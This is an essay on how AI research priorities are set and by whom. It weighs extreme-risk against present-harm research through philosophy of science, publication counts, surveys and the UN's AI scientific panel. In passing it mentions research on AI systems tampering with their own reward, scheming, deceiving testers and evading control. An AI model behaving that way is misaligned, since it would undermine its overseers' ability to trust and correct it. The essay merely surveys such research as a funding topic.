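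Polanyi's example was relativity. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC discussion programme what technical uses Einstein's theory might have. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded within months. The story counts against planners, but equally against the claim that researchers can tell which questions will have important uses. The bomb also came from a tightly directed programme, the Manhattan Project, which Bush's wartime office oversaw. Polanyi could reply that the project applied discoveries that free scientists had already made. That is a good reason to leave some research undirected, but he would be conceding that directed research can reach a chosen goal once the basic discoveries exist.

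Polanyi's argument also offers little support to experts who draw up lists of priorities. In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry, although he considered the exercise pointless at best, and he reported that the recommendations had almost no effect. He concluded that no central authority could improve on the separate choices of scientists and universities. This is a single episode, told by an opponent of the exercise, but if he was right, his argument supports letting researchers choose their own problems and counts against letting a committee choose for everybody.

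Polanyi's system requires scientists to publish their results, so that others can adjust to them, and to choose their problems independently. AI research only partly meets these conditions. AI companies can keep results secret, and AI safety researchers outside them depend heavily on one funder. Polanyi also expressly excluded research in company and government laboratories, where much AI research takes place. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate. Under a moderate version, AI funders would keep some money for proposals that nobody asked for, but they would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing disasters and how much on preventing discrimination.

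### The same scores can give opposite rankings

The philosopher Heather Douglas points out in *Values in Science* that even philosophers who wanted to keep social values out of scientific reasoning accepted that values help determine what scientists study.

Suppose the foundation asks experts to score three research areas from 0 to 10, first on how far the research would reduce extreme risk and then on how far it would reduce present harm. The trustees decide how much each aim matters by choosing two weights that add up to 1:

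priority = (weight for extreme risk × extreme-risk score) + (weight for present harm × present-harm score)

If the trustees choose weights of 0.7 for extreme risk and 0.3 for present harm, loss of control scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. The table shows the other results and how they change if the trustees swap the weights.

| Research area | Extreme-risk score | Present-harm score | Priority with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Priority with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
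|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Discrimination | 1 | 8 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Labour effects | 3 | 6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

Swapping the weights reverses the ranking, even though the experts' scores stay the same. Loss of control ranks first when the weight for extreme risk is above 6/13, or about 0.46, and discrimination ranks first when it is below that. To pick the top area, a trustee therefore only needs to decide whether the weight should be above or below 0.46, and knowing how neural networks learn won't help her decide that.

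The experts' scores still matter. Labour effects can't come first under any weights, because any weights that rank them above loss of control also rank discrimination above them. Trustees who knew nothing about AI could not have worked this out without the experts, and if they had guessed the scores, their ranking would have been worthless however carefully they chose the weights.

Experts dispute the scores too. Suppose a second group thinks that AI is unlikely to escape human control and scores research on this problem 4 instead of 8 for extreme risk. With the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the research's overall score drops to 3.4, behind labour effects at 3.9. A disagreement about facts has changed the top priority, even though the trustees' values are the same. The Singapore Consensus records a real disagreement of this kind, which a public vote on the weights would not settle.

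### Values also affect the scores

In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) gives a reason to doubt that experts can supply purely factual scores and leave all the values to the trustees. Evidence never completely proves a scientific claim, so a scientist has to decide when she has enough of it, and Douglas argues that how much is enough should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Doctors can reasonably accept a new drug for a deadly disease with no other treatment on weaker evidence than they would demand for a mild disease. Philosophers call the risk of being wrong in such a judgement inductive risk. Douglas uses studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, to argue that scientists should consider the consequences of error during the research itself as well as when they apply the results.

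Two experts could therefore read the same experiments on monitoring AI systems and honestly give different scores. An expert who most fears overlooking a useful safeguard might give an 8 after a few promising results. Another who fears that companies will rely on a safeguard that doesn't work might give a 5 until somebody repeats the experiments.

Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist requires, but not to replace evidence. *Science, Epistemology and Values* quotes her as saying that "a value is not evidence". An expert who gives an area an 8 because she wants it funded breaks this rule. Elliott, another philosopher of science, finds the distinction ambiguous. The trustees would also have trouble enforcing it, because an honest expert and a partisan one can give the same score.

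The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in the 1950s that scientists should assign probabilities to claims rather than accept or reject them. The foundation's experts could do something similar by giving a range, such as 5 to 8, and explaining which mistake worried them most. This would reduce the influence of their values but not remove it, because they would still have to judge when the evidence justified that range. Philosophers disagree about how much Douglas's argument proves. *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2022) contends that the argument may not refute the ideal of value-free science, because it shares that ideal's assumption that social values never determine what counts as evidence. The trustees would have to choose the weights whichever side is right.

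### Being right does not make anyone the boss

Even if researchers somehow knew the correct scores and weights, their claim to choose the priorities would still depend on the premise that whoever knows best should choose. The political philosopher David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the step from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient about an operation, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

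Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them the right to rule, because others may reasonably fail to recognise who they are. If knowing the truth gave people that right, believers in the true religion, whichever it is, could rule over everyone who doubted it. He proposes that a justification for power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which include many mistaken views but not crazy or vicious ones.

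In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he explained why sensible people might doubt experts as a group. Highly educated people may share some trait that distorts their moral judgement, and nobody can be sure of having identified every such trait. The job applicant could reasonably have this worry about the computer scientists who dominated the survey of 105 research areas.

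Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". But Estlund's defence of democracy does not rest on numbers alone. In his view, democratic decisions bind people partly because discussion and voting tend to do better than chance. He points out that a coin toss would also give everyone an equal chance of influencing a decision, since nobody would have any, yet nobody would accept laws made that way. He compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts, which bind people even when they are wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth. If the foundation followed this model, researchers would act as expert witnesses, giving testimony that the decision-makers need but not choosing the priorities themselves.

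According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote. Even if he is right about voting, his argument only identifies people who should not choose. It could justify excluding an ignorant trustee, but it offers no way to choose between two well-informed groups that weigh extreme risks and present harms differently. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens often have no reason to make a policy of obeying experts, or have reason to obey different ones. The applicant might trust researchers in AI ethics while the trustees trust researchers in AI safety, and both groups of researchers are experts.

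Estlund's argument is about governments, so it fits a private foundation only loosely, as do other theories built for states. It applies more directly to a ministry that spends taxes, or to anyone who says others must accept a list of priorities because experts wrote it. The list might give an applicant good reason to believe that a line of research will work, but no duty to adopt its priorities.

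### What informed representatives would choose

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, has tried to combine expert knowledge with everyone's values. He calls science well ordered when it pursues the questions that an ideal group would choose. The group's members represent every human perspective, including those of people not yet born. Scientists teach them what each line of research could achieve. Each member also learns how the results would affect the others and adjusts their wishes accordingly.

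Kitcher starts from the claim that there is no single standard of scientific significance. *Science and the Common Good* (2002) describes this as his main departure from his earlier views. If significance depends partly on what people care about, scientists cannot settle it alone. But people who don't know what research can do, or what others need, are likely to choose badly. Kitcher therefore judges research priorities by whether people would choose them once they knew both.

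Kitcher's position addresses the objection that the public is too ill-informed to set priorities. He rejects "vulgar democracy", in which science policy follows whatever citizens prefer, as firmly as he rejects rule by an elite. *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that setting up these two extremes lets him avoid the most plausible versions of each. For example, a funder run by experts who consult widely fits neither description.

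The larger problem is finding out what the ideal group would decide. Kitcher wrote that "any actual conversation of this type is impossible", and Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that nobody can predict the group's decision either. The group would have to consider the interests of everyone, present and future, and produce a complete list of projects with a level of support for each.

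Kitcher did offer one prediction, about medical research, which critics accuse of concentrating on treatments for well-off patients. He thought the group would adopt a fair-share principle, under which research on each disease should be proportional to its share of the suffering caused by all diseases, leaving aside how hard each one is to study. Larroulet Philippi replies that the group might equally favour the worst-off patients, or put equal effort into each disease. Suppose a funder has $20 million for two diseases, one causing 80% of the suffering and the other 20%. The fair-share principle gives them $16 million and $4 million, while equal effort gives them $10 million each. Kitcher's description of the group does not determine which split it would choose. Comparing different fields is even harder, because nobody has a common measure for the value of research on health, education and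 cosmology.

Kitcher defends his ideal of well-ordered science by arguing that reforms are guesses unless reformers have some idea of what they are aiming for. Larroulet Philippi replies, following the economist Amartya Sen, that people can recognise a reduction in discrimination as an improvement without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Arnon Keren goes further in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (2013) and argues that there is no reason to adopt the ideal at all.

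These objections rule out using Kitcher's group to calculate an agenda, but Sen's point implies that the trustees can still make improvements without knowing what the ideal group would decide. They can see that hearing from rejected applicants is better than ignoring them, and that explaining what each programme could achieve is better than asking for a snap opinion.

### When a danger may not wait

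Consulting people takes time, and some researchers expect dangerous AI within a few years. They can argue that experts should choose the priorities now, because a fairer decision might come too late. Wartime research gives this argument some support. Bush wrote that penicillin reached American troops in time to save countless lives because the government had coordinated its development. Polanyi accepted that in an emergency all scientists might willingly work on tasks of public interest.

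But in the Second World War, an elected government had decided there was an emergency, Vannevar Bush answered to the president, and he wanted the wartime controls removed when peace came. With AI, the experts who want to decide quickly are often the ones who say the danger is close, and other experts disagree with them.

Urgency is therefore a better argument for a quick provisional decision than for leaving experts in charge indefinitely. The foundation could start its control programme with $5 million, then hear from other people before deciding whether to continue. The most urgent work would then be under way if the danger is close, and $15 million would still be available for something else if the experts were wrong about the timing.

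### Who counts as affected?

The foundation would still have to decide which other people to hear from. The usual starting point is the all-affected principle, that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the thought that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control. On this principle, the job applicant has a claim to a say because a hiring algorithm can affect her, even if she doesn't know how it works.

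The principle fits badly with existing democracies, because states give votes mainly to their own citizens. A patient in Lagos cannot vote in British elections, even if British-funded research determines whether the chatbot she relies on is safe.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it can include far more people than expected. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argues that when a decision might affect every interest, all interests need representation. The control programme might prevent a worldwide disaster, so by this reasoning everyone on Earth would have a claim to influence how one foundation spends $20 million. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* calls Goodin's reading the only coherent one but notes that it defeats the principle's original purpose, which was to determine who belongs in a decision-making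 group.

*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* defends a narrower version of the principle, which counts only effects on people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. A patient whom a chatbot could seriously harm would then have a claim, but a user whom it merely annoys would not. Someone would still have to judge the cases in between.

Another option is to include many people but give some more influence. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that gives people more voting weight the more a decision affects them compared with others. They also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that gives everyone the same total voting power and lets them divide it among decisions. If each person had 100 points, the patient could put 90 of them toward medical chatbots and leave most other topics to people who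 cared more about them. Under the second rule, no official has to measure how much each person stands to lose, but people who misjudge their own risks would allocate their points badly.

Neither rule helps people who do not exist yet, and they may have the most at stake in research on extreme risks. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, argues that present decisions cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out does not violate the all-affected principle. A well-known puzzle about future people makes this odd-sounding claim easier to understand. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born under different policies. Someone who would never have existed under another policy can hardly complain that this one made her worse off.

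If Tännsjö is right, the all-affected principle also gives no claim to people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, so supporters of the control programme need another reason to count them. If he is wrong, people alive today have to guess what future generations would want, because the foundation can ask people in Lagos what it should study but can't ask people who haven't been born.

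## Do current agendas leave out what other people want studied?

If patients in Lagos would choose the same research questions as the computer scientists who advise the foundation, consulting them would make its agenda more legitimate but would not change it. To find out whether agendas would change, researchers have counted the topics that published papers cover, which shows clear gaps, and have asked experts and the public the same questions about AI. These surveys show people's fears and hopes but reveal much less about which research they would fund.

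### What safety researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to see which kinds of failure safety researchers try to prevent. They searched two academic databases up to 1 November 2023, followed the references of 11 influential papers, and sorted the results into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted or mislabelled data that make a system unreliable. The next largest dealt with lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing why a model gives a particular answer. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour such as an AI system tampering with its own reward, included the few papers that directly discussed threats to humanity's survival.

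Most of this research therefore concerned ordinary reliability, though the search terms partly influenced this result. Papers had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term for methods that tolerate bad data. The reviewers also excluded papers whose findings applied to only one narrow use of AI, so they would probably have left out a study of errors in a single medical chatbot.

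The search also ended just before safety research grew rapidly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers.

Almost three-quarters of the 2,182 safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its weaknesses) or alignment training (training a model to behave as intended). Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrusted AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Only about 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts.

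These figures could disappoint supporters of both the foundation's control programme and its harms programme. Most of the safety papers describe work that needs only a model and a computer. About 94% used automated metrics, while 1.1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in use. A student can test an attack on a chatbot overnight, but finding out whether the chatbot's advice harms patients may take months and require a hospital's cooperation.

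The figure of 1.3% probably understates the research relevant to extreme risks. Silva gave each paper one main area, so a study that looked inside a model for signs of deception could count only as interpretability. Silva also left out preprints, workshops and company reports, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that safety research often appears first as a preprint.

The low figures for present harms depend partly on how Silva defined safety. Silva deliberately used the narrow meaning found in AI companies' own risk policies, and classified most studies of social bias as ethics. To check that these labels had not produced the result, Silva also examined the wording of all 254 safety and ethics papers that focused on race. Only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others had found that safety measures caused harm, for example that filters for toxic language harmed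 speakers of African American English. A team that measured only how much abuse such a filter blocked would miss that harm.

*Brainrot* (2026) used a broader definition of safety and counted over 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of its sample, with discrimination and hate speech among the main topics. The neglected subject was cognitive and mental health, including addiction and the loss of skills, which had 10 papers out of 18,000. Because the results depend on the definition of safety, a funder who wants to know whether researchers neglect discrimination should count the papers on discrimination in every field. Silva found 1,778 on fairness and discrimination over the six years, nearly all of which the narrower safety count leaves out.

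### Companies and universities choose differently

These reviews describe the field as a whole, so they cannot show whether different decision-makers would have chosen different topics. Comparing the work of researchers at different employers gives better evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The papers were published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five AI companies and six American universities.

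Strauss and colleagues used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts for words linked to areas where AI products could do serious damage. About 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers matched, as did about 6% of all the universities'. The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so the table gives the count in each area per 1,000 papers.

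| Area | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

University researchers wrote about medicine and misinformation at more than twice the companies' rate. Company researchers wrote about accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, at twice the universities' rate. This is the pattern to expect if commercial interests affect the choice of topics, because a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product. But the two groups gave similarly little attention to persuasion and flattery, and none of the papers covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. Moving money from companies to universities would probably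 produce more research on medical AI, but it might add little on addiction.

Some rows are based on few papers. The companies' rate for misinformation, for example, is based on eight. A keyword search misses papers that use other words. Companies may also study a harm and keep the results to themselves, in which case nobody outside could use or check them. Strauss and colleagues cite a report that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons.

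Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives and to the philosophy that the model itself is the source of danger. Their counts can't show how much each of these matters, or how much depends on access to data. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, so a university team that wanted to study chatbot addiction might have no way to do it. A more representative board at the foundation could fund that team but couldn't give it access to the companies' records.

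### What experts and the public worry about

Researchers usually find out whether outsiders would choose differently by surveying them alongside experts. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and a separate group of AI experts. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. According to eWeek, which puts the number of experts at 1,013, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short.

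*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a June and July 2024 survey of 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed mostly about benefits. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers.

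The comparison is approximate because the researchers came from many countries and the public sample came from only one. However, researchers in Britain answered much like the others. Only 7.6% of the invited researchers took part, so their views may not be typical.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what worried them most about AI. About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and 4% named alignment and control, so extreme risks account for about 7% even if both are counted. Critics of current safety agendas can reasonably cite this result, but the question allowed only one main worry. A researcher who considers extinction unlikely might still want somebody to study it. The survey also took place two years before more than 1,200 company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", and opinions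 may have changed since.

Other experts, asked a different question, gave extreme risks much more weight. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, the study's 272 experts judged which harms would be most severe over the next five years. Their top five were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They thought that, if nothing changed, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

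People asked about severity tend to think of the worst outcomes, whereas people asked about their personal worries can also name likely but smaller ones. The foundation's trustees could accurately cite one survey to show that experts fear catastrophe and the other to show that most of them fear something else more.

The public also fears future harms. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public rated 71 statements about AI in ten years' time. One was that AI "can optimize itself", an ability that troubles many researchers who study loss of control. The public rated its risk at 43 and its benefit at 12, while the experts rated its risk at 30 and its benefit at 58. Giving the public more influence over this topic might therefore increase support for some research on extreme risks.

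Experts and the public also disagree about training data. Loakman and Lin (2026) asked in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* whether companies should be free to train AI on public material without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Among 76 academics and industry professionals, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of 212 members of the public. Loakman and Lin recruited people through mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for a whole population. They point out that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, because easier access to data can help their careers.

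Copyright also has the fewest papers in the table above, but this may not mean that researchers have ignored something the public wants studied. A novelist who objects to a company's use of her books may want a law or a court ruling, and might see another study as an excuse for delay.

### Fear of a harm is not a wish to fund research on it

Most of these surveys have the same problem. A man whose greatest fear is cybercrime may want more police officers rather than more research. His neighbour may not fear medical chatbots but still want research to improve them, because the nearest doctor is two hours away. If the foundation divided its $20 million according to how often people named each fear, it would give too much to cybercrime research and nothing to research on medical chatbots.

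The fears people report in surveys also depend on what they have just heard. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find ones that would mobilise the public. They argue that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A funder who ran a survey during a campaign using such messages might mistake the campaign's effect for a settled preference about research.

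O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey that came closer to asking about research. In it, 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, said what the field should put first. Of these, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Respondents did choose between research aims, but they were all members of the society. The majority could also include supporters of both the control programme and the harms programme, since both groups can claim that their work improves that balance.

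Joe O'Brien and colleagues asked about research directly in their survey of 105 research areas, but they too consulted only specialists. A better comparison would ask experts and members of the public to divide the $20 million between the foundation's two programmes, using the same descriptions of each. Health researchers have come closer to this by comparing the treatments patients want studied with those that researchers test. The AI surveys described here don't show how the public would divide the money.

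### The dispute over extreme risks and present harms

Without that evidence, researchers argue about priorities on other grounds. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson asked the basic question in the title of their 2023 *Science* article, "AI safety on whose terms?". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite the article when discussing "sociotechnical" AI safety, which would bring social, ethical and political considerations into technical research.

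*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes a complaint from each camp. In the distraction argument, people who put present harms first say that a focus on unlikely future disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. In what the paper calls the scoping argument, people on the safety side say that ethics researchers often call for justice or inclusivity without specifying anything an engineer could build or test.

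The case for putting extreme risks first begins with the size of the possible loss. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, who said in a 2023 interview that after extinction all other issues "cease to even matter". *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. As the title suggests, its reasoning resembles the 2015 paper's comparison with home insurance.

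Supporters can add that few researchers work on these dangers, so one more may find something important that nobody has tried. Silva's conference counts support this argument, although Silva wrote to criticise the safety field. They include more than 60 papers on fairness and discrimination for every paper mainly about the catastrophic risks listed earlier.

Silva objects that such a calculation depends on who defines a catastrophe, and argues that the effects of anti-Black racism are themselves catastrophic. Tegmark's remark is also too strong if taken literally, because it would rank any threat of extinction, however improbable, above every harm that people suffer now. His supporters also need to estimate the probability of extinction, about which experts disagree widely.

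Neither extreme risks nor present harms are clearly more neglected. *Brainrot* found that 10 of 18,000 papers were on mental and cognitive health, and Silva found that 28 of 69,290 were on catastrophic risks. The samples differ, but both shares are roughly one paper in 2,000.

Some researchers think the two sides could share much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that dividing problems into near-term and long-term is too simple, because methods for making systems robust or open to correction matter for both. *Mind the Gap!* notes that ethics researchers who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability are both trying to understand opaque models. If the foundation paid for a tool that showed which information a chatbot relied on, one team could use it to look for signs that the chatbot was deceiving its testers, and another could use it to find out whether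 a patient's race affected the chatbot's advice.

The tool would make the choice between the programmes less stark, but the trustees would still have to decide which tests to pay for. The teams would also find it harder to agree on what counts as proof of harm than to share the tool. The second team would need medical records and patients' cooperation as well, and Silva's figures suggest that safety researchers seldom use such evidence.

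The two groups also seldom work together. *Mind the Gap!*, by Roytburg and Miller, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one group. Collaboration between the groups depends heavily on a small number of people, and removing the 300 best-connected authors from the data raised the figure to 90.5%.

The two fields overlap more than this suggests, however. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both, so a funder who wanted joint projects could probably find people able to run them.

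### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The distraction argument includes a factual claim that researchers can partly test. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. They assigned participants to read five news items about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in a single style so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

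Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. People in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

In the first experiment, warnings about humanity's survival raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale. They also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18, whereas distracting people from those harms would have lowered it. The third experiment confirmed the effect on the existential harm rating but gave only weak support for the effect on the immediate harms rating.

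One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, but reading five short items once is very different from seeing years of news coverage.

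*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, treats the claim that discussing long-term risks distracts from present problems as simply false. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that such discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

The caution is justified because a person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, while a funder with a fixed budget can spend more on one only by spending less on the other. Suppose each of the foundation's programmes gets $10 million, and then the trustees read a frightening report about loss of control. They might remain just as concerned about discrimination and still move $5 million from the harms programme to the control programme. A survey of their concerns would find no distraction, even though the harms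 programme had lost half its money.

Warnings could also attract new money. If the same report led a donor to add $10 million, the trustees could raise both the control programme and the harms programme to $15 million. Whether funding for research on extreme risks crowds out funding for research on present harms therefore depends on where the money comes from, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study grants.

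Publication counts give a little indirect evidence. In Silva's sample, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and kept a fairly steady share of all accepted papers, even as safety research grew much faster. Ethics research might still have grown more without competition from safety research.

Researchers can't settle the question without knowing what each funder would otherwise have paid for. If a donor would have spent the money on malaria nets, supporting the control programme takes nothing from research on hiring algorithms. But a science ministry with a fixed budget for AI research has to take the money from another AI project, which might be the study of hiring algorithms.

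## Can an official scientific panel be both representative and independent?

People who sign an open letter choose themselves, and foundation trustees often choose one another. Members of an official scientific panel have a better claim to work on behalf of outsiders, because governments appoint them. But a government that helps choose a panel may also want to influence its findings.

The main example in AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the United Nations (UN) created in 2025. Its 40 members publish a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and can add shorter briefs on topics they choose. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a week later researchers in Sweden questioned the members' independence.

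### How the panel affects research without funding it

The panel assesses other people's studies. It gives no grants and may not prescribe policies, so it influences research agendas through what it emphasises. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists seven areas where the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions: productivity, jobs, the misuse of chemical and biological technologies, environmental costs, the AI supply chain, whether governance measures work, and how AI affects individuals and societies. The panel calls these areas examples and doesn't rank them, but a science ministry could easily turn the list into a call for proposals.

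Only one of the seven gaps, the misuse of chemistry and biology, is mainly about extreme risks. But the web page that introduces the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* describes its central warning as the failure of current safeguards to keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The trustees of the imaginary foundation might fund their harms programme after reading the list of gaps, or their control programme after reading the web page, and in either case they could truthfully say that they were following the UN panel.

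### How the UN chose the members

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the panel's design:

- The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, holds an open call and recommends 40 people on the basis of expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, appoints them for three years.
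- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
- Members serve in a personal capacity. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
- Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after their appointment.
- The co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views.
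- The Assembly may decide whether the panel continues during a wider review of digital policy at its session that opens in 2027.

The call ran for five weeks in autumn 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. António Guterres, then Secretary-General, sent the Assembly 40 names for 40 seats, so governments had no rival candidates to compare. Most of the selection therefore took place in his office, although he had to give due consideration to governments' nominees.

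This makes the Secretary-General more important to the panel than any single government. Guterres is stepping down after ten years, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical. The present members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, so if the panel survives the review, someone other than Guterres will draw up the next list.

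The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but the appointments went to a vote in February 2026. They passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. Guterres replied in effect that knowledge about AI was too unevenly spread. He said the panel would let all member states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

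The American objection exaggerates what the panel can do, since it cannot make rules or even recommend them. But its reports go to a new yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a country that doesn't want global rules has reason to object to a first step toward them. The objection also matters in practice because the panel needs information from American companies. Although 117 governments support the panel, the United States voted against it, and by the panel's own figures, institutions there produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025.

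### Whom the members represent

Part of the case for a UN panel is that other international initiatives leave out many countries. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven non-UN international initiatives on AI governance and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them. The panel's report repeats the figure and credits it to the UN's trade and development agency.

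The panel is much broader than most groups that set priorities for AI research. Its 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa, whereas the meeting behind the 2025 Singapore Consensus drew people from 11. Hanna Pitkin's term for this is descriptive representation, because the members resemble the people they serve in nationality and gender.

The resemblance has limits. The nationality rule balances countries rather than people, so Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 inhabitants, has as many members as India. Nationality is also a poor guide to where someone works. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists eight people with posts at universities in the United States, only two of whom count as American. The members from Senegal and Latvia both teach at Princeton. A foreign scientist at an American university may know her home country very well, but she applies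 to the same funders and uses the same computers as her American colleagues.

Most members are also professors or research directors, so the panel looks more like the world's AI researchers than the world's population. One exception is co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

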